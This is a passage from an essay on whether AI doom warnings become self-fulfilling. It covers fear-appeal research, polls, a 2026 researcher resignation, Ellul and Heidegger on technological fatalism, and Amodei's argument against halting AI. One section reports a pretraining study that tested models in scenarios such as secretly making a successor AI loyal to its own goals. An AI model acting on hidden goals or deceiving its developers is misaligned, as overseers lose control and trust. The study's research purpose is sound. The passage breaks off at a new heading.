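A prophecy of doom that states no conditions is short and alarming, and it gives listeners no safe outcome to imagine for themselves. But it doesn't tell them what to do. The Ninevites had to guess that repentance might help, and other listeners might as easily conclude that nothing will. The prophecy also proves false whenever it prompts people to prevent the disaster, so a prophet who saves a city may be ignored the next time. And anyone who announces certain doom while privately expecting people to prevent it is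 deceiving them, even if for a good purpose.

An explicit conditional avoids these problems. It names the action that people should avoid, it can remain true after they avoid it, and the speaker can believe it. The best-known warning about AI has a conditional as its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Human survival would not refute that claim if nobody had built the AI.

The weakness of a conditional warning is that it leaves both listeners and speakers room for evasion. Listeners can agree with it and assume that somebody else will keep the condition from being met. The speaker can leave the condition so vague that, whatever people do and survive, the speaker can claim it was never met. To prevent this, the speaker can say beforehand exactly which actions would meet the condition and how soon the disaster should follow.

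## Do warnings of catastrophe move people to act or to give up?

Amodei calls the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, presumably because people who hold it stop trying. Dupuy thinks people would do more to prevent a catastrophe if they pictured the future as fixed. Both make claims about how audiences react, and psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on frightening messages. On average, people move slightly towards doing what the messages recommend. But most of these experiments are about health, and studies of AI have usually measured worry or support for regulation instead of resignation.

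### Fear appeals

A fear appeal is a message that describes the harm people will suffer unless they do what it recommends. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder message or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the fear-appeal group scored 0.29 standard deviations higher (d = 0.29). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if fear appeals had no effect.

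Some of the messages also included reassurance that the recommended action would work, or that people were capable of doing it. These had an average effect of 0.43, against 0.21 for messages with neither. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages without this reassurance worked less well but still worked. That doesn't fit a strong version of several theories that people need the reassurance, which predicts that frightening them without it will backfire. Results varied a great deal from study to study, and some were negative, but frightening people did not reliably backfire for any type of message, audience or recommended behaviour. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones.

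In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) separated the effect of telling people that a recommended action works from the effect of telling them that they can do it. They combined 158 comparisons, covering 19,736 participants, and counted only intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals that said the action works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those that didn't mention whether it works. Telling people that they could do it made no detectable difference. Albarracín also worked on the first meta-analysis, and this one reuses about half of its material, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent meta-analyses would be.

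The messages closest to fatalism in this research cast doubt on the remedy, for example by warning that people can catch HIV even if they use a condom. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 such comparisons, with 1,311 participants and an average effect of 0.23. These messages didn't make people give up. But "condoms can fail" is much milder than "nothing can save you", and researchers rarely test anything harsher, probably because they think it unethical to undermine people's confidence that they can protect themselves.

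The best evidence that reassurance matters comes from a smaller group of 19 comparisons in which experimenters varied whether a frightening message included it. Messages that offered a working remedy did much better than messages that offered no remedy or cast doubt on one, with a difference of 0.79.

### From health to the climate

About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis were about health. A smoker can quit without anyone else's agreement, and doctors know that quitting helps. But nobody can stop superintelligence alone, and no government has yet shown that a ban would work.

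Still, the health research gives some reason to expect that conditional warnings move more people than bare prophecies do, because they imply a remedy, although bare prophecies might move some people. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals had about twice as much effect when the recommended behavior was a single action, such as a vaccination, as when it was a repeated one, such as regular exercise. If that holds for politics, a frightening message about AI would be better at getting people to sign a petition than at keeping them in a campaign for years.

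Climate change is a closer comparison because it also requires collective action, and here the evidence for fear appeals is weaker. Tannenbaum and colleagues report an average effect of 0.24 for messages about the environment or society, from 13 samples. Bigsby and Albarracín report only 0.06, from 11 comparisons with 2,228 participants. An effect of 0.06 would put the average person who saw the message ahead of about 52% of the comparison group. Neither analysis separates the climate from other topics in this category or compares hopeful messages with fatalistic ones, so we can't learn from them whether people stop trying when they hear that it is too late.

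The second figure may be lower partly because Bigsby and Albarracín left out attitudes, which are easier to change than conduct. Fear appeals about vaccination generally improved people's attitudes and intentions, according to *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles. But only one study checked what people did afterwards, and it found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many had a tetanus vaccination.

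### Experiments with messages about AI

Critics often say that stories about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The sample was 10,800 people, according to a summary by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Participants still prioritized bias, misinformation and job losses over doomsday scenarios. The University of Zurich (2025), where both researchers work, reported that people remained aware of present threats even after seeing apocalyptic warnings.

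This is good evidence that warnings of catastrophe don't distract people from present harms, but it is weak evidence about whether they cause despair. People can keep worrying about biased software while believing that nobody can prevent extinction, so a question about present harms might not have detected fatalism about superintelligence alone.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging for people who warn about extinction. It reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans, which tested 18 messages on six themes to find out which would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

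This method ranks the 18 messages against one another, so one theme would have come first and another last whether all the messages had made people keener to act or all had discouraged them. The survey shows that people found extinction less compelling than unemployment, but not that hearing about extinction made them passive. Finding a theme compelling may not lead to political action either. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

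Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, want campaigners to concentrate on everyday harms. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so most will dismiss a message as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Tannenbaum and colleagues' results give this argument little support. They tested several predictions of the theory behind it, and none held up. Fear appeals that mentioned death generally worked, but had no detectable effect when they asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem.

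People who attended a talk and discussion about the book at Harvard in March 2026 answered the same questions before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk among 89 attendees rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them.

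The question was about the risk from "unimpeded AI development", so the attendees were estimating a conditional danger. Someone could answer 70% and still expect governments to step in. The attendees' support for action didn't fall as their alarm grew. But they had chosen to attend, almost all of them already wanted action, and the survey recorded their views just after the event, not their later actions.

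### What the polls ask

Some Americans expect superhuman AI and still want a pause, which suggests that believing it is coming does not always make people passive. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that a majority expected somebody to build superhuman AI. It also found that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until somebody proves it safe, while only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. At least 14% must therefore have both expected superhuman AI and supported a pause, and the real overlap is probably much larger.

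The institute describes this as support for regulation despite the "perceived inevitability" of the technology. But someone may expect superhuman AI only because governments are doing nothing, and want a pause for that reason.

Other polls find both pessimism and demands for action. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% a positive one, while 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and found that most preferred safety measures to either an outright ban or no rules. So the public's worry doesn't translate directly into support for the ban that the most pessimistic writers want.

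None of these polls included a question about whether people have given up. YouGov (2026) came close when it asked 1,099 Americans in the spring to pick their feelings about advances in AI from a list. Among respondents, 54% chose "cautious", 23% "hopeful", 23% "scared", 14% "overwhelmed" and 11% "indifferent". The list didn't include "hopeless" or "resigned". Three quarters of respondents wanted more regulation, which suggests that at least some of them thought it could help, though people can also approve of a policy that they expect to fail.

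The figures for confidence in the remedy are worse. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Fox News poll from January in which 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023. If fear appeals about AI work like those about health, this lack of confidence may limit their effect more than any lack of fear. Trippenbach and colleagues mention that people in an earlier five-country survey saw AI as something that "happens to them", which suggests they felt powerless, though perhaps only as individuals.

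### After Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. In the first, he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, that "Neither company is acting responsibly" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). This accusation makes sense only if the companies could behave differently. By September 13 the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as safety researcher Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI had received.

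*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, Coxon's former colleague, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Axios reported that Senator Sanders was calling senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In the same week, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee. He warned that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment.

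The order of these events can't show that the warning spurred people to act, although it looks as if it did. Christiano's appointment came within days of the post, and companies usually take longer to choose a director. Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres, and AI systems had become far more capable during the previous year. Support for rules was already high as well. In August, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reported that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Repeating the question could show whether support had risen since the post, but not whether the post was the reason.

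Nobody can know how opinion would have moved in September 2026 without Coxon. Even if the episode did change opinion, people saw a resignation, an accusation, a senior colleague's agreement and a frightening number all at once, so nobody could tell which of them did it. Earlier warnings from eminent people had much less effect. Trippenbach and colleagues note that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the well-known public statements of 2023. So the content of the warning probably mattered less than who gave it, or when.

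Readers who became discouraged but didn't say so left little record, as with the comments on Yudkowsky's 2022 post. The view count only counts how often the posts appeared on people's screens, so it can't be used to identify these readers either.

### How a warning could help to fulfil itself

A warning could make a catastrophe more likely by discouraging the people who might have prevented it. Experiments on fear appeals suggest that this isn't the usual reaction, but they measure average reactions among ordinary people, and much of the technical work on AI safety depends on a small group of specialists. A warning that brought a million people into a campaign but drove fifty of the best researchers out of the field would look like a success in a survey of the public. The alignment researcher who told Ladish that Yudkowsky's pessimism had hurt their motivation is one example of this danger,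 but it doesn't show how common such discouragement is.

Warnings may also make rivals race harder. A warning that superintelligence could kill everyone implies that it would be extremely powerful. A company or government that believes the part about power, but thinks it could keep control, has a new reason to build it first. One that believes the whole warning has no such reason, because the winner would die too.

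There is little evidence that warnings speed up the AI race. Axios reported that some people took Hubinger's statement for "fear marketing", weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. If investors found the danger impressive, the warning may have helped fund more powerful models. But the companies already had strong commercial reasons to compete, and the race Coxon complained about had begun long before his post. To show that warnings speed it up, someone would have to find decisions that companies or governments made differently because of those warnings.

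The third possibility is that a language model trained on many descriptions of dangerous AI might learn that this is how an AI behaves, even if nobody despairs or competes. Training text includes science fiction about murderous machines and technical papers about how AI might deceive people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this possibility by training small language models from scratch on different texts.

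The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model chose the bad action. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of scenarios but not the second.

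| Training text | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on ordinary web text behaved worse than the one that had read very little about AI, which supports the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Adding more bad examples had a smaller effect, and none on the second set. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% doesn't show a general preference for misbehaviour.

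These results come from models before post-training, when developers teach a model to be helpful and safe. After post-training, the model given extra stories of bad behaviour did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct, though some of the harm lasted when they added such stories in other ways. The good examples still helped after post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

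The experiment's results are hard to apply to the most advanced systems because Tice and colleagues' models were far smaller, had much simpler post-training, and only had to choose between two written answers. They could not have carried out a deception over many steps. The filter also removed far more than warnings, including ordinary discussion of AI and stories about evil robots, so the study doesn't show how much harm the pessimists' own writing does. It also gives no reason to think conditional warnings are safer in this respect, since "If we build it, it will deceive us" describes a deceptive AI as clearly as "It will deceive us".

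Even if warnings make AI somewhat more dangerous, they may reduce the overall risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligence and a 50% chance that it then kills everyone, for a total risk of 45%. If a warning lowers the first figure to 80% but raises the second to 55%, the total falls to 44%. If it instead raises the second to 60%, the total rises to 48%. Nobody knows the real figures. But Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, which suggests that developers could reduce the harm without asking anyone to keep quiet. Many of those examples described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it.

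## Did Ellul and Heidegger regard technology as fate?

Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger both denied that technology is fate, despite their reputation as fatalists. Ellul wrote that his forecasts were a matter of probability, and Heidegger wrote that what he called destining is "never a fate that compels". But both also wrote passages that seem to leave people with almost nothing to do, and those passages have shaped their reputations more than the denials have.

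### Technique and the most efficient method

Ellul published his main book on the subject in French in 1954. Its title means "Technique, or the Stake of the Century", and a stake is something people can still win or lose. The English translation of 1964, *The Technological Society*, omits the stake from its title.

Ellul used "technique" to mean all the methods people arrive at by reason and choose for their efficiency, in every field of activity. The term covers machines such as the power loom, but also double-entry bookkeeping, advertising campaigns and athletes' training plans.

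Ellul argued that people no longer really choose between methods, a condition he called the automatism of technical choice. Once a method is shown to get better results than its rivals, people adopt it, and anyone who holds out falls behind. In his example, when surgeons become able to perform an operation that used to be impossible, nobody decides whether the operation should exist.

Ellul also thought that technique grows without anybody directing it, which he called self-augmentation. Thousands of engineers, clerks and managers each make small improvements, and the growth speeds up because a method from one field is often useful in several others. People also use new techniques to solve the problems that earlier ones caused. Cars lead to traffic jams, so cities hire traffic engineers. Ellul believed that no civilization could reverse this growth once it was under way.

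Finally, Ellul held that technique is autonomous, meaning that politics, economics and morality no longer decide its course. *Freedom and Destiny in the Philosophy of Technology* (Lewin, 2006) quotes him calling it "a reality in itself, self-sufficient, with its special laws and its determinations". On this view, a minister who believes she is directing a country's energy policy mostly approves whatever her experts have found to be most efficient.

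The philosopher Andrew Feenberg thinks Ellul greatly overstates this autonomy. One reason to agree with him is that a method is efficient only for some purpose, and somebody has to choose the purpose. Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, gives the example of a speed bump, which makes drivers slow down whether or not they respect the speed limit. It is an efficient way to make a street safer but a poor way to move traffic quickly, so a council can't decide whether to build one on efficiency alone.

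The Amish are another difficult case for Ellul. Thomson describes how their communities live with a new device, sometimes for years, before deciding whether it will bring people together or pull them apart. They have accepted electric barbecues and rejected cars, although a car is more efficient than a horse. Ellul could reply that a small religious community doesn't change the society around it. That may be true, but then the automatic choice of the more efficient method is a strong tendency rather than a law.

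### Ellul's foreword of 1964

Ellul answered the charge of fatalism in a foreword to the American edition. "Fatalism is not involved; it is rather a question of probability", he wrote. He asked readers to remember that everything in the book depends on a condition, which is that people fail to pull themselves together and assert themselves. He then named three things that could prove his forecast wrong:

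1. A general war could destroy so much that no technological society would be left.
2. A growing number of people could become fully aware of how technique threatens their personal and spiritual lives, and could decide to assert their freedom by upsetting its course.
3. God could intervene and change the direction of history or the nature of human beings.

A mass awakening is the only one of these that people could sensibly try to bring about. They wouldn't start a world war to prevent what Ellul predicted, and they can't arrange for God to intervene. Ellul thought that the awakening and the divine intervention lay outside sociology, so he left them out of his analysis. The book is therefore a projection of what will happen if nothing interrupts the present course. Similarly, a demographer may project that a village will be empty in forty years if nobody moves there, without claiming that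 it is impossible for anyone to move there.

Ellul was not strictly a fatalist, because he thought technique was less likely to prevail if enough people resisted it.

Another passage in the foreword is harder to reconcile with this. Ellul says that an individual's acts and ideas have no influence, here and now, on social, political or economic mechanisms. Taken alone, this could just mean that one person can't do what millions could. Lewin observes that market researchers and advertisers can predict what many customers will do much better than what one will do, even though each customer chooses freely. For the same reason, a sociologist who studies large groups can ignore individual choices without denying that they exist.

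But Ellul also meant that there is a collective reality that is independent of individuals and largely determines the choices open to them. He did not think a society was the sum of what its members do. If he was right, it is unclear how a growing number of awakened people could upset the course of technique, because their separate efforts wouldn't simply add up. The words "here and now" leave open that individuals could gain influence they lack at present, but Ellul doesn't explain how.

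He didn't offer a solution either. He wanted to wake his readers up and let them work out what to do next. This is consistent with his denial of fatalism, since a doctor who diagnoses an illness without knowing the cure need not think it incurable. But a reader who accepts the whole argument has a reason to resist without knowing how.

Many readers have found the book fatalist anyway. Matlack thinks it still deserves attention but agrees with critics that its argument sometimes sinks into "angsty fatalism". The 1994 essay *Technological Pessimism* describes technology in Ellul's work as a prison that is "totalitarian, autonomous, 'demonic,' and insidious". It also warns that looking only at his views on technology misses much of his thought. Ellul was a Protestant who reasoned dialectically, by setting opposed ideas against each other, and his sociology presents only one side of the argument.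 *The future (and the now) according to Jacques Ellul* (2012) concludes that his thesis is "perhaps not as deterministic or fatalistic" as some critics claim.

Some of this disagreement probably arises because people have read different parts of the book. Ellul wrote the foreword about ten years after the book, so his first French readers never saw it. The main text describes technique's advance at length and in the present tense, much as Jonah announced the fall of Nineveh without saying that repentance could prevent it.

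Ellul is more careful in his later work. In *The Technological System* (1980), he says that the technical system is not closed, so nobody should imagine it developing without limit. He dismisses the completely technical city in Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* as a myth that will never come true. Technique could still take over most of life on this view, but the view rules out the total takeover that his critics often say he predicted.

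### Heidegger's enframing

Heidegger's best-known essay on technology also came out in 1954. In it, he asked how the world looks to people who live among the efficient methods whose spread Ellul studied.

In *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays*, Heidegger accepts as correct the ordinary view that technology is a human activity and a means to human ends, even when the technology is a jet aircraft or a power plant. But he thinks this view misses what is new about modern technology, and that people who regard technology as neutral understand it least of all.

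Heidegger calls technology a way of revealing, meaning a way in which things appear to people as one sort of thing or another. A peasant sows a field and watches over the seed as it grows, while a mining company sees the same land as a coal deposit. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, whereas a modern power station extracts energy, stores it and distributes it on demand. A wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine for hundreds of years and left the river as it was, but a hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water power. Heidegger grants that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, but only as something the holiday industry keeps available for tour groups to inspect.

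Heidegger calls things seen in this way "standing-reserve", or stock that is ready for use. An airliner waiting on a runway, for example, matters only as available transport. He thinks people are beginning to look like stock too, and cites the expression "human resources". A forester may walk the same path as his grandfather, but the paper industry's need for cellulose now dictates his work.

Heidegger uses "enframing" (*Gestell*, an everyday German word for a frame such as a bookrack) for the way of revealing in which everything appears as stock to be ordered. Enframing is not a machine or the sum of all machines, and people with few machines could still see the world this way. He believes seventeenth-century physicists already did when they began to treat nature as a system of forces they could calculate in advance.

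The danger Heidegger has in mind is very different from the one AI pessimists describe. He fears that people will come to see themselves as stock and lose the ability to see anything in any other way, which could happen even if every machine were perfectly safe. He writes that the threat doesn't come in the first instance from "potentially lethal machines".

### "Never a fate that compels"

Heidegger didn't think anybody had decided to see the world as stock. He thought the change happened neither "beyond all human doing" nor "decisively through man". He makes the same point about Plato, who held that the things around us are imperfect copies of eternal Ideas. According to Heidegger, Plato was responding to how reality already appeared to people and didn't cause it to appear that way.

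Heidegger uses the word *Geschick*, translated as "destining", for whatever starts people on a way of revealing. He connects it with *schicken*, "to send". In ordinary German *Geschick* can also mean fate, and he immediately warns readers against that meaning. Destining "holds complete sway over man", he writes, but it is "never a fate that compels". He distinguishes his view from the common remark that technology is the fate of our age, if "fate" means "the inevitableness of an unalterable course".

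Heidegger also thinks that pushing on blindly with technology and rebelling helplessly against it come to the same thing, because both the enthusiast and the rebel react to the machines without noticing the way of seeing behind them. People become free, in his sense, by noticing it. A property developer, for example, may have learned to see every meadow as building land. He didn't choose to see meadows this way and can't stop just by deciding to, but if he notices the habit, he may begin to see that a meadow could be something else as well.

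Heidegger even finds some hope in the danger. He quotes the poet Friedrich Hölderlin, who wrote that where danger is, "the saving power" grows too. Heidegger thinks people can help it grow "here and now and in little things", by reflecting on technology and perhaps through art, though he says "no one can tell" whether art will be able to do this.

Heidegger's view is clearly not that nothing anyone does can matter. But in the same pages he writes, "Human activity can never directly counter this danger," and adds that human achievement alone can never banish it. The words "directly" and "alone" leave room for people to contribute, but his claims still rule out countering the danger by most of the usual means, such as passing a law against it.

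### Waiting for the turning

In *The Turning*, Heidegger (1977) denies that people are "helplessly delivered over to technology" and says the truth is "the direct opposite". But he also says that people will never master or overcome technology by their own efforts, because to do so they would have to be masters of what he calls Being, roughly the way anything is present to people at all. Nobody can change the way things are present by an act of will, because every decision a person makes already depends on how things appear to that person.

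Nevertheless, the change can't happen without human cooperation. Heidegger compares it to getting over grief. A mourner can't end the grief by deciding to, but nobody else can get over it for them. Technology would still exist after such a change, just as the loss remains after the grief, but it would no longer dominate how people see everything else.

Heidegger says the turning will come suddenly and nobody knows when or how. He thinks knowing would be ruinous, because the human task is to wait attentively. He wants people to ask "How must we think?" before "What shall we do?", and he regards thinking as a real form of action.

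These statements are hard to test by asking what an action would cause, because Heidegger denies that the turning will have a cause. He says that Being neither brings anything about nor is brought about by anything else. But he does make human readiness a necessary condition, so the turning can't come unless people prepare, and it may come if they do. On his account, preparation affects what can happen, which is enough to clear him of strict fatalism, although he doesn't indicate how large the effect is.

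Heidegger put the point most starkly in a 1966 interview with *Der Spiegel*, published only after his death in 1976. He said that neither philosophy nor any other merely human thought or effort could directly change the state of the world, and that "only a god can save us." All people could do was prepare, through thinking and poetry, for the god to appear or to stay away.

Heidegger denied that people's situation in the technological world was an inescapable fate. He did so in the same Der Spiegel interview in which he said that "only a god can save us", a remark many readers have taken to mean that people can do nothing more to help themselves. He also said that a reversal could come only from the place where the modern technological world had originated, and that people couldn't bring it about by adopting Zen Buddhism. He would have had no reason to discuss where a reversal could start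 if he had thought it impossible.

### Feenberg and Heidegger's defenders

Feenberg is the best-known critic who finds fatalism in Heidegger. As Thomson explains, Feenberg sorts theories of technology by whether they treat technology as neutral or as carrying values of its own, and by whether they hold that people can control its effect on history. He thinks Heidegger was right that technology changes the people who use it and isn't just a set of tools, but wrong to deny that people can control its effect on history.

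The best evidence for Feenberg's view is a passage from a 1955 speech by Heidegger, which both Thomson and Lewin quote. Heidegger says that no commission of statesmen, scientists and technicians, and no conference of business leaders, "can brake or direct the progress of history in the atomic age". This is a claim about the course of events, so it goes beyond the claim that nobody can choose how the world appears to them. The groups he lists are the ones that would negotiate a treaty or write a safety standard.

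Feenberg traces the mistake to what he calls essentialism, the belief that technology has one fixed nature. In *Heidegger and Marcuse* he writes that Marcuse saw technology as still evolving and "not a fixed destiny as it is for Heidegger". He objects that Heidegger overlooks the choices people make when they design things. If a factory's new machines require less skill than the old ones, somebody chose those machines, and the workers might have chosen others. Feenberg wants the public to have more control over such decisions and complains that Heidegger leaves "no room for a different technological future".

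Feenberg also objects to *Gelassenheit*, usually translated as "releasement" or "letting-be", the attitude Heidegger recommends towards technology. According to *On Heidegger's Concept of Freedom*, Feenberg takes it to mean that the dangers of technology are unavoidable, so people can only let go and accept what comes.

Thomson thinks that Feenberg exaggerates. Heidegger compares the "essence" of technology to the essence of a house or a state, meaning the way it works, develops and decays. He says explicitly that he doesn't mean something permanent that all machines have in common. An essence of this kind has a history and can end. Thomson quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who says that "we are not stuck with" our habit of treating everything as a resource.

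Thomson also denies that releasement means resignation. Heidegger advises people to use technical devices while staying free to let go of them at any time. Thomson's example is again the Amish, some of whom leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls won't interrupt their life together. Living this way is active and requires a community to make and enforce decisions. The example is odd evidence for Heidegger's view that organised effort can't direct technology, since the Amish direct it on a small scale through rules.

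Thomson concedes that Feenberg is probably right to say Heidegger leaves no room for democratic control of technology, because Heidegger had an "excessively dim view of democracy". In the Spiegel interview, Heidegger said he was not convinced that democracy was the right political system for a technological age. He had once looked to politics for a new beginning, and in 1933 and 1934 he made speeches on Hitler's behalf. According to Thomson, Feenberg ignores Heidegger's hope for another beginning because Feenberg thinks the politics it led to have discredited it.

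Lewin defends Heidegger more radically, by rejecting the question of whether people or technology are in control. Both answers, he argues, assume that something with a will must be in charge. People who think that technology has taken over have moved this will from people to machines, so that technology becomes "a huge ugly monster". Lewin admits that one can read Heidegger this way, but he thinks that reading is unhelpful.

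Lewin thinks freedom lies in how people respond to what they haven't chosen, not in the power to do whatever they like. Musicians, for example, don't choose their talent, but it doesn't imprison them, and they are free in how they take it up. In the same way, people don't choose the age they are born into or how the world appears in it, but they can respond to it well or badly. *Heidegger on Freedom and Technology* (2025) also sets out to correct Feenberg, and reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that we are thrown into a way of seeing that we didn't choose, which is our destiny but "not a despairing fate", and that we can have a free relationship with technology only if we recognise this.

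The comparison with talent shows how something nobody chose can be compatible with freedom, much as Chrysippus tried to show with his cylinder. But musicians know that they should practise to develop a talent, and they are also free to ignore it. Heidegger doesn't think people can simply choose to leave enframing behind. Near the end of his article, Lewin asks whether this way of thinking would answer the ecological and social crises that come with technology, and replies that we are not ready to say.

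Feenberg asks whether people can redesign or halt a technology. Lewin responds with an account of what freedom is, which doesn't answer that question. A town deciding whether to let a company dam its river needs an answer to it. Heidegger's defenders have shown that he thought the age of enframing could end, but not that he thought people could end it deliberately.

### How much is left for law and politics

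Neither Ellul nor Heidegger believed the outcome would be the same whatever people did. Ellul thought a mass awakening could prove his forecast wrong. Heidegger thought people had to be ready before things could change. Critics who use either man as the standard example of a fatalist about technology ignore what he wrote on this point.

But both Ellul and Heidegger leave very little for laws, policies or organised movements to do, for different reasons. Ellul doubted that they would be strong enough. A government that restricts an efficient method has to resist its own experts, its industries and its rivals, and he saw no sign that enough people wanted it to. This is a claim about how societies behave, so evidence could refute it. Every case in which people have rejected a more efficient method and kept to that decision counts against it.

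Heidegger thinks that people who try to bring technology under control are still treating the world as something to manage, and that they need to get over this attitude. "So long as we represent technology as an instrument", he writes, "we remain held fast in the will to master it." A law could therefore be strong enough to achieve everything it was meant to and still leave the danger he cares about untouched. No example of a successful law could refute his view, but for the same reason his view is a poor guide to what laws can achieve.

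This difference matters when the danger is a particular machine. Apart from his remark about the atomic age, most of what Heidegger says is compatible with a government banning a weapon or closing a power plant, because he is talking about how people see the world, not which devices they build. Ellul, by contrast, would expect a ban on a powerful machine to fail, because in his view people adopt whatever works best and nobody can reverse the growth of technique.

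Yudkowsky suggested asking people to name the minimum policy they think would prevent a disaster. Neither Ellul nor Heidegger would have had one to name, so on that question alone both would look like fatalists. Heidegger is more accurately called a fatalist about policy but not about technology, just as some AI pessimists have given up on technical research but not on survival. Ellul comes close to the same position, but he left open the possibility that enough people would one day refuse to go along.

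## Is the building of superintelligence itself treated as inevitable?

Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional warning becomes a forecast of unavoidable doom if one believes that somebody will build superintelligence regardless of what others do. This belief comes mainly from people other than the pessimists. Ellul expected bans on powerful machines to fail because people adopt whatever works best, and some AI developers now say much the same about their own product.

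### Amodei's case against stopping

Near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the method is too simple to keep from anyone, because powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He argues that if one company declined to build it, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He doesn't see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop, given AI's military and economic value and how little means the world has of enforcing a halt.

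The same essay dismisses the belief in inevitable doom as false. Someone can consistently be sure that powerful AI is coming and still expect people to survive it. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can still choose not to build superintelligence, but have almost no chance of surviving it if somebody builds it soon. Amodei thinks people have little choice about building powerful AI but good odds of surviving it. Someone would have to conclude that humanity is doomed only if they agreed with Amodei about whether people can choose not to build it and with Yudkowsky and Soares about the odds of survival.

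Amodei also claims less than the word "untenable" suggests. Each step of his argument describes what would happen if some builders stopped and others carried on. He claims that nobody could get everybody to stop, not that AI would appear even if everybody did. This is pessimism about politics. But he also writes that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or perhaps when people first controlled fire. That does treat powerful AI as inevitable, because it implies that no decision since then could have prevented it.

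His own remedy casts doubt on the idea that nobody could enforce a halt. He wants democratic countries to deny authoritarian ones advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thinks would hold them back by a few years. The democracies could then use their lead to build AI more carefully, under common rules for their own companies, and still finish first. He calls this a "slight moderation", and says in a footnote that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". If they do, then AI may be simple to build, but it requires scarce chips, and a few governments can decide who gets them. Those governments could also use export controls to help enforce a halt, though they would have to stop building too, and a country that learned to make its own chips could evade the controls.

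Mowshowitz reads the passage as a commitment to keep racing. He supports the chip controls but complains that Amodei doesn't discuss building the capacity to slow down later if needed. This is a good objection even if Amodei is right about present politics, because governments can prepare for an emergency without agreeing that it has arrived. But Mowshowitz doesn't explain in any detail how governments would enforce a slowdown on an unwilling rival.

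He also quotes Harlan Stewart of MIRI, who accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic said it should act as if the situation might be very dangerous until it had enough evidence to the contrary. In the 2026 essay, Amodei wants stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" before he supports much more significant action. He thinks there is a decent chance that such evidence will emerge. But if nobody can substantially slow AI down, it is hard to see what that action could be, other than stricter safety rules for AI that companies keep building at nearly full speed.

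### Mechanize and the stream

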